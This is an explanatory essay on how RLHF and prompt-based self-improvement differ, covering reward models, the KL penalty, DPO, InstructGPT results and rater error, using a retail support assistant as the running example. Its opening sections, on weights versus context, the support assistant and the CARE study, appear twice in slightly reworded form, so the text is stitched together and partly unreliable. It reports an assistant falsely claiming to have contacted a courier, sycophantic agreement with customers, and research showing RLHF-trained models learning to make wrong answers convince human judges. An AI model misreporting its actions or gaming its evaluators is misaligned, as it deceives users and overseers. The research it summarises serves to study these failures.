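# Reinforcement learning from human feedback and prompt-based self-improvement: how they differ and what each assumes about the model's reliability

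## Two ways to change a model's behaviour: through its weights or through its context

A language model is a program that continues text by estimating how probable each possible next word is. A chat assistant is a language model trained to continue a conversation helpfully. Its answers can be improved by changing the numbers inside the model, called weights, or the text it is given, called context. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which helped to produce ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, developers collect people's judgements of the model's answers and adjust the weights to favour the answers people prefer. Prompt-based self-improvement changes only the context. A model already in use is asked to criticise and rewrite its own answer, or to write notes that will guide its later work.

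Both methods need a judge, meaning whoever or whatever decides that one answer is better than another. The choice of judge is separate from the choice of what to change. Changes to the weights often rest on human judgement and changes to the context on the model's own, but many existing systems pair them differently.

### What weights and context are

Today's language models are neural networks, built from layers of simple units that pass numbers to one another. The strength of each connection between units is called a weight. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains, a training algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. In pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the model over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model through further training on chosen examples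 and through reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward can come from human preferences, as in RLHF, or from checking whether a mathematical answer or program is correct, as in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Once the developer deploys the model, its weights usually stay fixed.

The context varies from one use to the next. It is all the text the model has to go on when it produces an answer, including instructions, the conversation so far, documents from a search and notes from earlier work. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes how the model generates text. The model turns the context into a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the context and repeats the process. Each step draws from P(next token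 | context), and the weights fix the function P. Most assistants also have a system prompt, an opening instruction placed before whatever the user types. The model's own output becomes part of the context too, so the model can be asked to criticise its last answer without any special mechanism.

The same weights can therefore do different jobs. The 2025 draft of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) takes a guest's complaint about a noisy hotel and adds different endings to it. If the text ends with "In short, our stay was", the model supplies a negative verdict. If it ends with a request for a French translation, the model supplies one. Training fitted the weights to predict the continuations of many kinds of text, and these two texts have different continuations. Only the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes for each context, differ between the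 two runs.

There is a mathematical sense in which context acts like a change of weights. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, studied the standard building block of these models, where an attention layer gathers information from the context and hands it to an ordinary layer with a weight matrix W. Write A(C, x) for the attention layer's output when it processes token x together with context C, and A(x) for its output without the context. The next layer computes W·A(C, x). Exactly the same result comes out if one deletes the context and replaces W with W + ΔW, where

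ΔW = W·(A(C, x) − A(x))·A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

Multiplying ΔW by A(x) gives W·(A(C, x) − A(x)), which is the contribution the deleted context would have made. This update is a mathematical equivalence, and no computer actually performs it. Because ΔW depends on the token x, it is different at every step, and no ΔW persists beyond the text. In practice, a sentence about refund deadlines influences the model only while it is in the context, whereas a change to the weights is present in every conversation, whatever the topic.

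Changes to the text can still have large effects. *RRSI* (Lee, 2026) revised only the harness, the software around a fixed model that includes its prompts, tools, memory and control flow, and gained up to 14.1 points on the tasks used for tuning. The gain was at most 4.7 points on five other benchmarks, so much of the improvement was probably specific to the tuning tasks. Changes to the harness can also do harm. In Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench*, adding tools, skills or specialist helper agents caused agents (models that take actions through tools) to fail at tasks they had solved before, even though their weights stayed the same. The benchmark's measure of retained ability fell by as much as 34.7%.

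The distinction between training a model and using it has become less clear. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods that update some or all of a model's weights while it is in use, for instance by adjusting small add-on modules in response to the data it processes. Developers also periodically retrain deployed models and release new versions. Still, a company that rents a model normally has no access to its weights, so it can change only the context.

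### A support assistant with three defects

Suppose a retailer in that position runs a customer-support assistant on another firm's model, and the assistant has three defects. It tells customers that they have 30 days to ask for a refund, although the retailer has cut the period to 14. When a return involves several items, a discount and a delivery charge, it sometimes adds up the refund wrongly. And when a customer insists on something false, such as that the guarantee covers a phone dropped in the bath, it tends to agree. This last habit is called sycophancy, which means saying what the user wants to hear instead of what is accurate.

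Each defect gives a customer a wrong statement, but the causes differ. The model gets the deadline wrong because its information is outdated. The rule changed after the model learned it, or after someone wrote the help page that the model reads. The model has all the figures it needs for the refund total but makes a mistake in using them. Sycophancy is a general tendency that can spoil an answer on any subject.

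*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a real assistant of this sort that handles refunds and compensation for a food-delivery business in seven regions. The model receives its business rules, tools and instructions through the context, so when the company revises a rule, the deployed model has to follow the new text without a change to its weights. Before a failure is used for training, a separate stage checks whether the cause was the model, an instruction document, a tool or the checking process itself. Training on failures caused by a bad document would teach the model to compensate for the document. So if the retailer's assistant says 30 days because an old help page is still in its context, the fix is to replace the page.

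Changing weights has risks too, because fixing a few failures can damage the model's other abilities. Jiang and colleagues trained their model on a small batch of corrected failures using preference optimisation, a relative of RLHF. The model then defaulted to passing customers straight to human staff and completed only 15.1% of simulated cases. The training method they adopted instead kept the figure at 94.1%.

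### Who decides that an answer is better

*From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026), a survey of self-improving systems, distinguishes three things that descriptions of such systems tend to merge: the source of the feedback, its form, and the rule for deciding whether to keep a change.

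## Two ways to change a model's behaviour: through its weights or through its context

A language model is a program that continues text by calculating how probable each possible next word is. A chat assistant is a language model with extra training in holding a conversation. Developers and users can improve its answers by changing the numbers inside the model, called its weights, or the text that goes into it, called its context. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which helped to produce ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, developers collect people's judgements of the model's answers and adjust its weights to favour the answers that people prefer. Prompt-based self-improvement changes the context and leaves the weights as they were. A model already in use is asked to criticise and rewrite its own answer, or to write notes that will guide its later work.

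Both methods need a judge, a person or system that decides whether one answer is better than another. The choice of judge is separate from the choice to change the weights or the context. Changes to the weights often rely on human judgement and changes to the context on the model's own, but many existing systems use other combinations.

### What weights and context are

Today's language models are neural networks, layers of simple units that pass numbers to one another. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight. A training algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains. In pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the model, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model, partly through further training on chosen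 examples and partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward can come from human preferences, as in RLHF, or from checking whether a mathematical answer or a program is correct, which developers call reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Once the developer deploys the model, its weights usually stay fixed while people use it.

The context varies from one use to the next. It is all the text the model has to go on when it produces an answer, including instructions, the conversation so far, documents from a search and notes from earlier work. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes the procedure. The model turns the context into a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the context and repeats the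 cycle with the longer text. Each step draws from P(next token | context), and the weights fix the function P. Most assistants also have a system prompt, an opening instruction that goes before whatever the user types. A request to criticise the last answer needs no special mechanism, because the model's own output is already part of the context it continues from.

The same weights can therefore produce quite different behaviour. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in a draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, take a guest's complaint about a noisy hotel and append different endings to it. The model gives a negative verdict when the text ends with "In short, our stay was", and a translation when it ends with a request for French. Training fitted the weights to predict what comes next in many kinds of text, and these two texts are likely to continue differently. Only the model's activations, the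 intermediate values it computes afresh for each context, differ between the two runs.

There is a mathematical sense in which context acts like a change of weights. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, studied the standard building block of these models, where an attention layer gathers information from the context and hands it to an ordinary layer with a weight matrix W. Write A(C, x) for the attention layer's output when it processes token x together with context C, and A(x) for its output without the context. The next layer computes W·A(C, x). Exactly the same result comes out if one deletes the context and replaces W with W + ΔW, where

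ΔW = W·(A(C, x) − A(x))·A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

Multiplying ΔW by A(x) gives W·(A(C, x) − A(x)), which is the contribution the deleted context would have made. This update is a mathematical equivalence that no computer actually carries out. Because ΔW depends on the token x, it is different at every step, and no ΔW outlasts the text. A sentence about refund deadlines influences the model only while it is in the context, whereas a change to the weights is present in every conversation, whatever its topic.

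Changes outside the weights can still have large effects. In *RRSI*, Lee (2026) kept the model fixed and revised only its harness (the prompts, tools, memory and control flow around it), gaining up to 14.1 points on the tasks used for tuning. The gain was at most 4.7 points on five benchmarks not used for tuning, so much of the improvement was probably specific to the tuning tasks. Adding to a harness can also make performance worse. In Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench*, agents (models that take actions through tools) failed at tasks they had solved before because testers had added tools, skills or specialist helper agents. The benchmark's measure of retained ability fell by as much as 34.7%, even though the weights did not change.

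The line between training and use has become less clear. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods that update some or all of a model's weights while it is in use, for instance by adjusting small add-on modules in response to the data it receives. Developers also retrain deployed models from time to time. But a company that rents a model normally cannot change its weights, so it has to work through the context and the tools around the model.

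### A support assistant with three defects

Suppose a retailer in that position runs a customer-support assistant on another firm's model, and the assistant has three defects. It tells customers that they have 30 days to ask for a refund, although the retailer has cut the period to 14. When a return involves several items, a discount and a delivery charge, it sometimes miscalculates the refund. And when a customer insists on something false, such as that the guarantee covers a phone dropped in the bath, it tends to agree. Researchers call this last habit sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy.

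Each defect gives a customer a wrong statement, but the causes differ in kind. The model gets the deadline wrong because it has outdated information. The rule changed after the model was trained, or after someone wrote the help page that goes into its context. For the refund total, the model has all the figures it needs but makes a mistake in using them. Sycophancy is a general tendency that can spoil an answer on any subject.

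*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a real assistant of this sort, which handles refunds and compensation for a food-delivery business in seven regions. The model receives its business rules, tools and instructions through the context, so when the company revises a rule, the deployed model has to follow the new text without a change to its weights. Before a failure goes into training, a separate stage determines whether the model, an instruction document, a tool or the checking process caused it. Training on failures caused by a bad document could teach the model to compensate for the document. So if the retailer's assistant says 30 days because an old help page is still in its context, the fix is to replace the page.

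Changing weights also carries risks. When Jiang and colleagues trained their model on a small batch of corrected failures using preference optimisation, a method related to RLHF, the model started passing customers straight to human staff and completed only 15.1% of simulated cases. The training method they adopted instead kept the figure at 94.1%.

### Who decides that an answer is better

*From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026), a survey of self-improving systems, distinguishes three things that are easy to confuse: where the feedback comes from, what form it takes, and the rule for deciding whether to keep a change. An experiment from November 2026 shows why the rule deserves attention. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Ren (2026) tested seven methods for improving agents' prompts, skills and memories on six models. The methods produced useful revisions, but the scores used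 to select them were so noisy that selection was no better than chance at telling useful revisions from harmful ones. As a result, errors accumulated over the rounds.

In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (Chen, 2026), models repeatedly rewrote instruction documents by human experts, with no task, trial or judge's verdict to guide them. After thirty rounds, agents that used the documents scored 15 points lower on average on SkillsBench, one of the benchmarks in the study. The rewriting first removed what the model would not have written by itself, which was largely what made the experts' documents useful. A retailer's own refund rules are an example of this kind of knowledge.

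Crossing the two questions gives six combinations.

| Who judges | The weights change | Only the text changes |
|---|---|---|
| People | RLHF | A user's correction, saved as a note |
| The model itself | Training on the model's own ratings | The critique-and-revise loop |
| An outside test | Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | A loop that runs software tests and rewrites the code |

In the critique-and-revise loop, a model answers, criticises its answer and rewrites it. *SELF-REFINE* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early example. RLHF changes the model's weights using human feedback, while the loop changes only the context, using the model's own criticism. These two differences make a direct comparison hard to interpret. If RLHF fixes a defect that the loop doesn't, that may be because the defect was in the weights, or because people saw something the model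 missed.

A saved correction is a good test of the table. A manager sees the assistant quoting 30 days and writes back that the limit is 14. The assistant stores a note, which is included in later conversations. The weights have not changed, but a person supplied the judgement, so it would be odd to say the model corrected itself. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) allows for updates that the system generates alongside human feedback or approval, but does not count a stored record as self-evolution until the system uses it. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) also requires a lasting effect on behaviour, which rules out an instruction that the model follows only once.

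The model still does some of the judging here, since it words the note and may do so incorrectly. The correction may also come from someone who isn't a reliable source. If a customer supplies a false "correction", a sycophantic assistant could save it as a rule and repeat it to everybody. A further check before the note goes into use would help, but some memory systems have none. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* gives two examples, ACE and A-MEM, which add new notes without separately testing whether they improve performance.

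Training on a model's own ratings is the reverse case. Jiang and colleagues cite Self-Rewarding Language Models, a method that trains a model using the scores it gives its own responses. The weights change, as in RLHF, but no person compares the answers, so the method relies on the same assumption as the critique-and-revise loop. If the retailer's assistant gave high scores to agreeable replies, this training would make it more agreeable with everyone. Jiang and colleagues warn that a model which both produces and evaluates answers can reinforce its own confident mistakes. For that reason, they used a different developer's model to find and diagnose the failures, and a person approves each release. A second model doesn't fit neatly into the table because its verdict comes from outside but can be wrong in ways that a calculator cannot.

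A coding assistant can also use software tests to correct its work. It writes a program, runs the tests, reads the error messages and rewrites the program until the tests pass. This is only partly self-correction, because the model writes each revision but the tests determine whether it is accepted. The model has to interpret an error message, which is easier than noticing the failure unaided. The retailer could similarly use a calculator to check refund totals. These checks catch only some errors. A program can pass an incomplete set of tests and still be wrong, and a calculator given the wrong list of returned items will confirm the wrong total.

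### Two senses of reliability

Saying that self-improvement needs a reliable model conflates two abilities, either of which a model may lack: judging from the order, the policy and the draft reply whether the reply is right, and reporting that judgement and acting on it.

When the retailer's assistant adds up a refund wrongly and finds no error when asked to check, its judgement has failed. The case of the customer with the wet phone is less clear. The model may be unable to tell that the guarantee excludes the damage, or it may answer a neutral question about the guarantee correctly and still agree with the customer who insists. A critique step can use the model's knowledge if it answers the neutral question correctly, but otherwise a request for criticism mostly produces more text based on the same misunderstanding. A critique-and-revise loop can fail because the model doesn't notice the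 error, doesn't state it in the critique, or doesn't rewrite the answer accordingly.

A model's report can also differ from what it did. The defects that Jiang and colleagues screened out of their training conversations included replies in which the assistant falsely claimed to have contacted a courier. Their simulated tests therefore check the state of the order, rather than the model's own description, to establish whether a refund or cancellation took place.

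Human judges can fail in both ways too. A rater in RLHF may be unable to tell which of two answers is right, or may know which is right and still choose the more pleasant one. But RLHF does not require the model to judge its own answers during training. It relies on the raters, and on whatever turns their judgments into a training signal.

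## How reinforcement learning from human feedback works

Developers usually turn raters' judgements into a training signal by training a second model, the reward model, to predict them. They first train the language model on examples of good answers. Then they collect people's comparisons of its answers, fit the reward model to those comparisons, and use the reward model's scores to train the language model by reinforcement learning. A penalty keeps the language model's outputs close to those it gave before reinforcement learning. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described these steps for InstructGPT, OpenAI's predecessor to ChatGPT, and later methods built on them.

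RLHF uses people's comparisons of answers because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who wants a funny reply. People can recognise one, but they would struggle to list the criteria. RLHF therefore assumes that a numerical score can capture what the user wants, and that a neural network can learn to estimate that score from people's feedback.

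### Supervised examples

A newly pre-trained model continues text rather than answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook (Lambert, 2025, updated September 2026), illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has no post-training, named George W. Bush and then ran on into an executive order, an online gambling law and a note about the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, gave Bush's name and dates in office and stopped.

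Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model this question-and-answer format. People write answers to sample prompts, and training adjusts the weights to make each token of those answers more probable. InstructGPT's training set for this stage had about 13,000 prompts. Reinforcement learning starts from the resulting model, which usually also serves as the reference model.

Imitation is limited because each example shows one acceptable answer but not which answers to avoid, and because someone has to be able to write that answer. Picking the better of two replies is easier than writing a good one, and the comparison also gives the model a worse reply to move away from.

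### Human comparisons

The developers next take a prompt, let the model generate several answers and ask a rater to rank them. Take the retailer's customer who insists that the guarantee covers a phone dropped in the bath. One reply politely explains that it doesn't, and another agrees with the customer. The rater picks one, and the data set records the prompt, the winner and the loser. (The retailer only rents its model, so this work falls to the firm that made it.)

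Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank between four and nine answers at a time. Ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, so the 33,000 prompts in this data set would have yielded roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons. About 40 contractors produced the data for InstructGPT. OpenAI chose them with a screening test, partly for their ability to spot harmful answers, and gave them detailed instructions. It told them to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

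A comparison records which of two replies a rater preferred, but the preferred reply may still be wrong. If both replies miscalculate a refund, the rater still chooses one. Training also tends to discard the strength of the preference. Lambert describes early work at Anthropic in which raters used an eight-point scale, from strongly preferring one answer to strongly preferring the other, but the reward model's training used only which answer they preferred.

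### The reward model

To get from choices to scores, developers need a rule that connects the two. Most use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. If the rewards are equal, the formula gives a 50% chance that raters prefer A. If A's reward is higher by 1, then exp(−1) is about 0.37 and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, so raters should prefer A about 73% of the time. A difference of 2 corresponds to 88%, and a difference of 3 to 95%.

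Training runs the formula backwards. The choices are known and the rewards are not, so the algorithm looks for rewards that make the observed choices probable. For each pair it computes a loss, a measure of how badly the prediction missed:

loss = −log sigmoid(r_winner − r_loser)

The loss is 0.31 when the reward model scores the winner 1 point above the loser, and 1.31 when it scores the winner 1 point below. The algorithm adjusts the reward model's weights to reduce the average loss over all pairs. The reward model is a converted language model. OpenAI took a supervised model, removed the final layer, which produces token probabilities, and trained the rest to output a single number for a prompt and an answer.

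The predictions depend only on the differences between rewards. Adding 10 to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes none of them, so a high reward by itself doesn't mean that an answer is good. The formula also assumes that preferences are consistent. If raters prefer A to B 73% of the time, and B to C 73% of the time, then A's reward must be 2 higher than C's, and the formula predicts that raters will prefer A to C 88% of the time. Real raters may not be this consistent, in which case training can only find the rewards that best fit their choices.

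### Reinforcement learning with a penalty

Once the reward model exists, nobody has to read the language model's answers during training. The language model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. InstructGPT used about 31,000 customer prompts for this stage. Reinforcement learning is needed because choosing a token is a discrete step, and gradients of the reward can't pass through it. The algorithm instead learns from the scores of sampled answers.

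The reward model is only an estimate, and it is least trustworthy on answers unlike those the raters compared. A language model that pursued the score alone could drift towards answers that score well and serve users badly, a problem known as over-optimisation. Developers therefore charge the model for moving away from the reference model. Training maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

In this expression, x is a prompt, y is the model's answer, and E[r(x, y)] is the average reward. The probability of answer y to prompt x is π(y | x) under the new model and π_ref(y | x) under the reference model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two models are by averaging log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the new model's answers. It is zero when the two models give the same probabilities, and it grows when the new model often gives answers that the reference model rarely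 gave. The number β sets how much the divergence counts against the reward.

This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use as the starting point for their own method. At the best trade-off, the quantity r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) must be the same for every possible answer to a prompt. If it were higher for one answer than for another, shifting a little probability towards the first would improve the total. Solving for π gives

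π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. In words, an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β).

Suppose the reference model corrects the customer with the wet phone 10% of the time and agrees with him the other 90%, and the reward model scores the correction 1 point higher. With β at 0.5, the correction's weight is 0.1 × exp(2), or about 0.74, against 0.9 for agreeing. Its share of the total is 0.74/1.64, or about 45%. With β at 0.25, its weight is 0.1 × exp(4), or about 5.5, and its share rises to about 86%. The last column of the table gives the same calculation for a reply that the reference model produces once in a million times.

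| β | Multiplier for a reward advantage of 1 | An answer at 10% rises to | An answer at one in a million rises to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 23% | about 3 in a million |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 45% | about 7 in a million |
| 0.25 | 55 | 86% | about 55 in a million |

With β at 0.5, training stops at 45% even though the correction is the higher-scoring reply, because going further would add more to the penalty than to the average reward. Going from 10% to 45% adds 0.35 to the reward and 0.20 to the penalty. Going from 10% to 86% would add 0.76 to the reward and 0.79 to the penalty, which is worse than not training at all.

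The same arithmetic applies if the raters are wrong. If they had favoured the agreeable reply by the same margin, training with β at 0.5 would have raised its probability from 90% to 98.5%.

Even with the penalty, OpenAI's models did worse after reinforcement learning than GPT-3, the model they started from, on some public benchmarks, including tests of reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. OpenAI greatly reduced these losses by mixing updates on ordinary pre-training text into the reinforcement learning.

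### Rare answers and repeated rounds

The last column of the table shows a limitation. Raters might love a reply that explains what the guarantee excludes and then offers the customer a price for the repair, but if the reference model almost never writes such a reply, it stays rare after training. An advantage of 1 raises its probability from one in a million to at most 55 in a million. Even that is optimistic, because the algorithm learns only from answers it has sampled, and the reply has about a one in ten chance of appearing at all in 100,000 answers to this prompt.

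The most direct remedy is to add new demonstrations. If people write a few hundred replies of this kind and developers repeat the supervised step, the model might produce such replies 10% of the time instead of one time in a million, which is often enough for reinforcement learning to make them more common.

Repeating the procedure also helps. If the developers make the model that corrects the customer 45% of the time the new reference model, then train again with the same rewards and β still at 0.5, the correction rate rises to 86%, the same as after one round with β at 0.25. Each time the reference model is reset, training can move the model further from the original, so repetition weakens both the penalty's restraint and the protection it provides.

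Repeating the procedure is safer with new human judgements. Ouyang and colleagues note that developers can keep collecting comparisons on the current best model, train a new reward model on them and then train the language model again. Raters then see the model's current answers, including any that exploit a mistake in the old reward model. Most of Ouyang and colleagues' own comparisons, though, came from the supervised models. Lambert reports that Meta collected preference data for Llama 2 in 14 batches and ran five rounds of RLHF. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes repetition as normal in commercial systems, where developers keep revising the comparisons, test prompts, safety policies and reward models.

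### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to leave out the separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), rearranges the exact solution so that the reward is on the left:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, which makes it very expensive to estimate. But the Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and Z(x) is the same in both, so it cancels. What remains is a prediction of the raters' choices that uses nothing except the language model's own probabilities:

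P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(β log(π(A | x) / π_ref(A | x)) − β log(π(B | x) / π_ref(B | x)))

In the wet-phone example, β is 0.5. The probability of the correction rose from 10% to 45%, and the logarithm of that ratio is about 1.5. The probability of agreement fell from 90% to 55%, which gives about −0.5. The difference is 2, multiplying it by β gives 1, and the sigmoid of 1 is about 73%, the same as before. Developers can therefore pursue the same objective without a reward model or reinforcement learning by adjusting the language model's weights until this formula fits the recorded comparisons.

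In tests on models of up to 6 billion weights, DPO controlled the sentiment of generated text better than PPO did, and it matched or beat PPO at summarising and single-turn dialogue. The equivalence holds for the ideal solution, but the two methods can produce different results in practice. DPO in its basic form learns from a fixed set of comparisons, while reinforcement learning keeps generating new answers as the model changes and uses the reward model to score them. Lambert thinks reinforcement learning still prevails at large developers despite its complexity, although he concedes that the reasons are hard to identify. DPO still learns from the raters' choices through the same formula, so their mistakes affect it too.

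### What InstructGPT achieved

In their best-known result, Ouyang and colleagues found that raters preferred answers from their smallest InstructGPT model, which had 1.3 billion weights, to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights and had been through pre-training only. When both models had 175 billion weights, raters preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time.

Part of that gap arose because GPT-3 was a poor assistant by default. When the researchers added a few well-chosen worked examples to its context, InstructGPT's win rate against it fell from 85% to 71%. The examples gave GPT-3 some of the improvement that training achieved, but far from all of it. Supervised fine-tuning improved GPT-3 more than the examples did, and reinforcement learning added a further gain.

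The raters who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who had produced none of it agreed 77.3% of the time. The second group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first, so the model is unlikely to have learned only the preferences of its own raters. Similarly, reward models predicted the choices of new raters with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for raters whose data they had trained on. Both groups came through the same suppliers, so it is unclear how far these results extend to the public.

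Preference and accuracy mostly improved together. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, such as summarising, InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. One exception was on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. The 1.3-billion-weight InstructGPT model, which raters had preferred to the much larger GPT-3, was slightly less truthful on this test than a GPT-3 of its own size. The InstructGPT models also sometimes failed to notice when an instruction rested on a false premise, the same mistake the retailer's assistant makes about the phone.

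### Human preferences in training today

In 2022, post-training centred on preference comparisons. Lambert now describes them as one of three main components, beside supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Preference training mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to measure, with a smaller effect on ability. The open recipe for Tülu 3 uses about a million supervised examples, about a million preference pairs and about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. DeepSeek R1, one of the first reasoning models with a published recipe, shifted the emphasis to large-scale training on checkable problems, with preference reward models used at the end to refine the result.

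According to *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), rewards based on automatic checks are reliable but need outcomes that software can verify, while reward models based on human preferences work almost anywhere but need comparisons and can be opaque. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that even in mathematics, where answers can be checked, developers still have to decide whether to reward style or length as well as correctness, and by how much.

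For answers that software can't check, the main alternative to human raters is another language model. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while an AI comparison costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human judgements are noisy but not very biased, while AI judgements are consistent but biased. Bias is the bigger problem for training because it pushes the model in the same direction every time. The rule is rough, since Lambert also lists biases of human raters that trained models pick up, such as favouring flattery and long answers.

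Developers still use human comparisons. The system card Anthropic released with Claude Opus 5 (2026) says that the company engages workers through data platforms for tasks including "preference selection". Anthropic was also an early user of AI feedback, through Constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against written principles. Lambert says that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, but that AI feedback has clearly not replaced human data altogether.

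The biggest recent change is the spread of rubrics, written lists of criteria for a good answer. Lambert reproduces one for a request to suggest five mysterious artefacts for a museum exhibition. Its criteria include exactly five objects, each from a different culture and period, and clear, engaging writing. A judge model marks an answer against each item, and software combines the marks into a reward. A rubric for the retailer might require that a reply state the 14-day limit and promise nothing that the guarantee excludes. Rubrics make the standard visible, unlike a single learned score, but the quality of the reward depends on how well the judge model applies them.

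Rubric-based training still uses human preferences, but in different places. *C2* (2026) uses ordinary comparisons, which record only which of two answers won, to train one model to write rubrics and another to apply them. The model that applies them also learns to reject rubrics that look unreliable. *Open Rubric System* (2026) tests its rubrics against human preferences before proposing them as a reward. On four benchmarks for reward models, the rubrics matched those preferences better than strong conventional reward models did. The same paper, from February 2026, says that most reinforcement learning for general-purpose models still relied on reward models that output a single score.

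The Chinese company DeepSeek has gone further and dropped conventional reward models altogether, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), its report on its models of that name. It uses rules and test cases to score tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, the language model being trained also judges the answers, using rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answers. DeepSeek reports better results from this arrangement with only a minimal set of human annotations.

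## What RLHF assumes about raters, reward models and training

The case for RLHF has four premises:

1. Raters can tell better answers from worse ones.
2. The reward model predicts how raters would judge answers they have not seen.
3. Its predictions stay accurate when training pushes the language model towards high scores.
4. The behaviour that the model learns in training carries over to real use.

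None of these assumptions requires the model to detect its own faults, which is RLHF's main advantage over self-critique. Training can make the retailer's assistant give in to insistent customers less often even if it cannot detect that it does so.

The drawback is that errors pass from one step to the next, since a reward model that predicts raters perfectly also predicts their mistakes.

### Random and systematic errors

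RLHF can tolerate some random errors by raters. Suppose careful readers would always prefer the better of two replies, but haste reverses 30% of the recorded choices at random. The better reply still wins 70% of its comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives it a reward advantage of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The same holds when careful raters would disagree. If a share p of them would prefer a reply, and chance reverses a share e of the choices, the reply wins a share e + (1 − 2e)p of its comparisons. As long as e is below half, the reply wins more than half its comparisons whenever p is above half. Random errors shrink the difference between two rewards but leave the better reply ahead, and more comparisons make the estimate more precise.

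Systematic rater errors push in the same direction each time, and training can amplify them. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a convincing but wrong answer to a correct one. The wrong answer then has a reward advantage of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Under the penalised objective, training multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by (0.6/0.4)^(1/β), which is about 58 when β is 0.1. A model that initially gave each answer half the time would then give the wrong one about 98% of the time.

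Adding raters does not help when each one is wrong more often than right. If 101 people judge independently and each is right 40% of the time, a majority vote is right only about 2% of the time, whereas it is almost certain to be right if each is right 70% of the time.

Agreement between raters does not show that their judgements are correct, because raters who share a misconception can also agree. To detect a systematic error, someone has to compare the raters' judgements with answers established in some other way.

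### When wrong answers become more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison on two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The researchers recruited 35 experienced readers to judge the first task and 10 students with Python experience to judge the second. The judges saw answers from a model before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had produced them. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and they earned more for correct judgements.

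For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models, and the other on people's assessments of arguments about reading passages. For programming, they had too few human assessments to train a reward model. A pilot study had found that the students mostly wrote a few simple tests, so the researchers imitated this by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark.

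| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval after RLHF | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, assessments of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, simulated rater | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases while correctness barely changed. The last two columns cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, and people found the later version's wrong answers more convincing.

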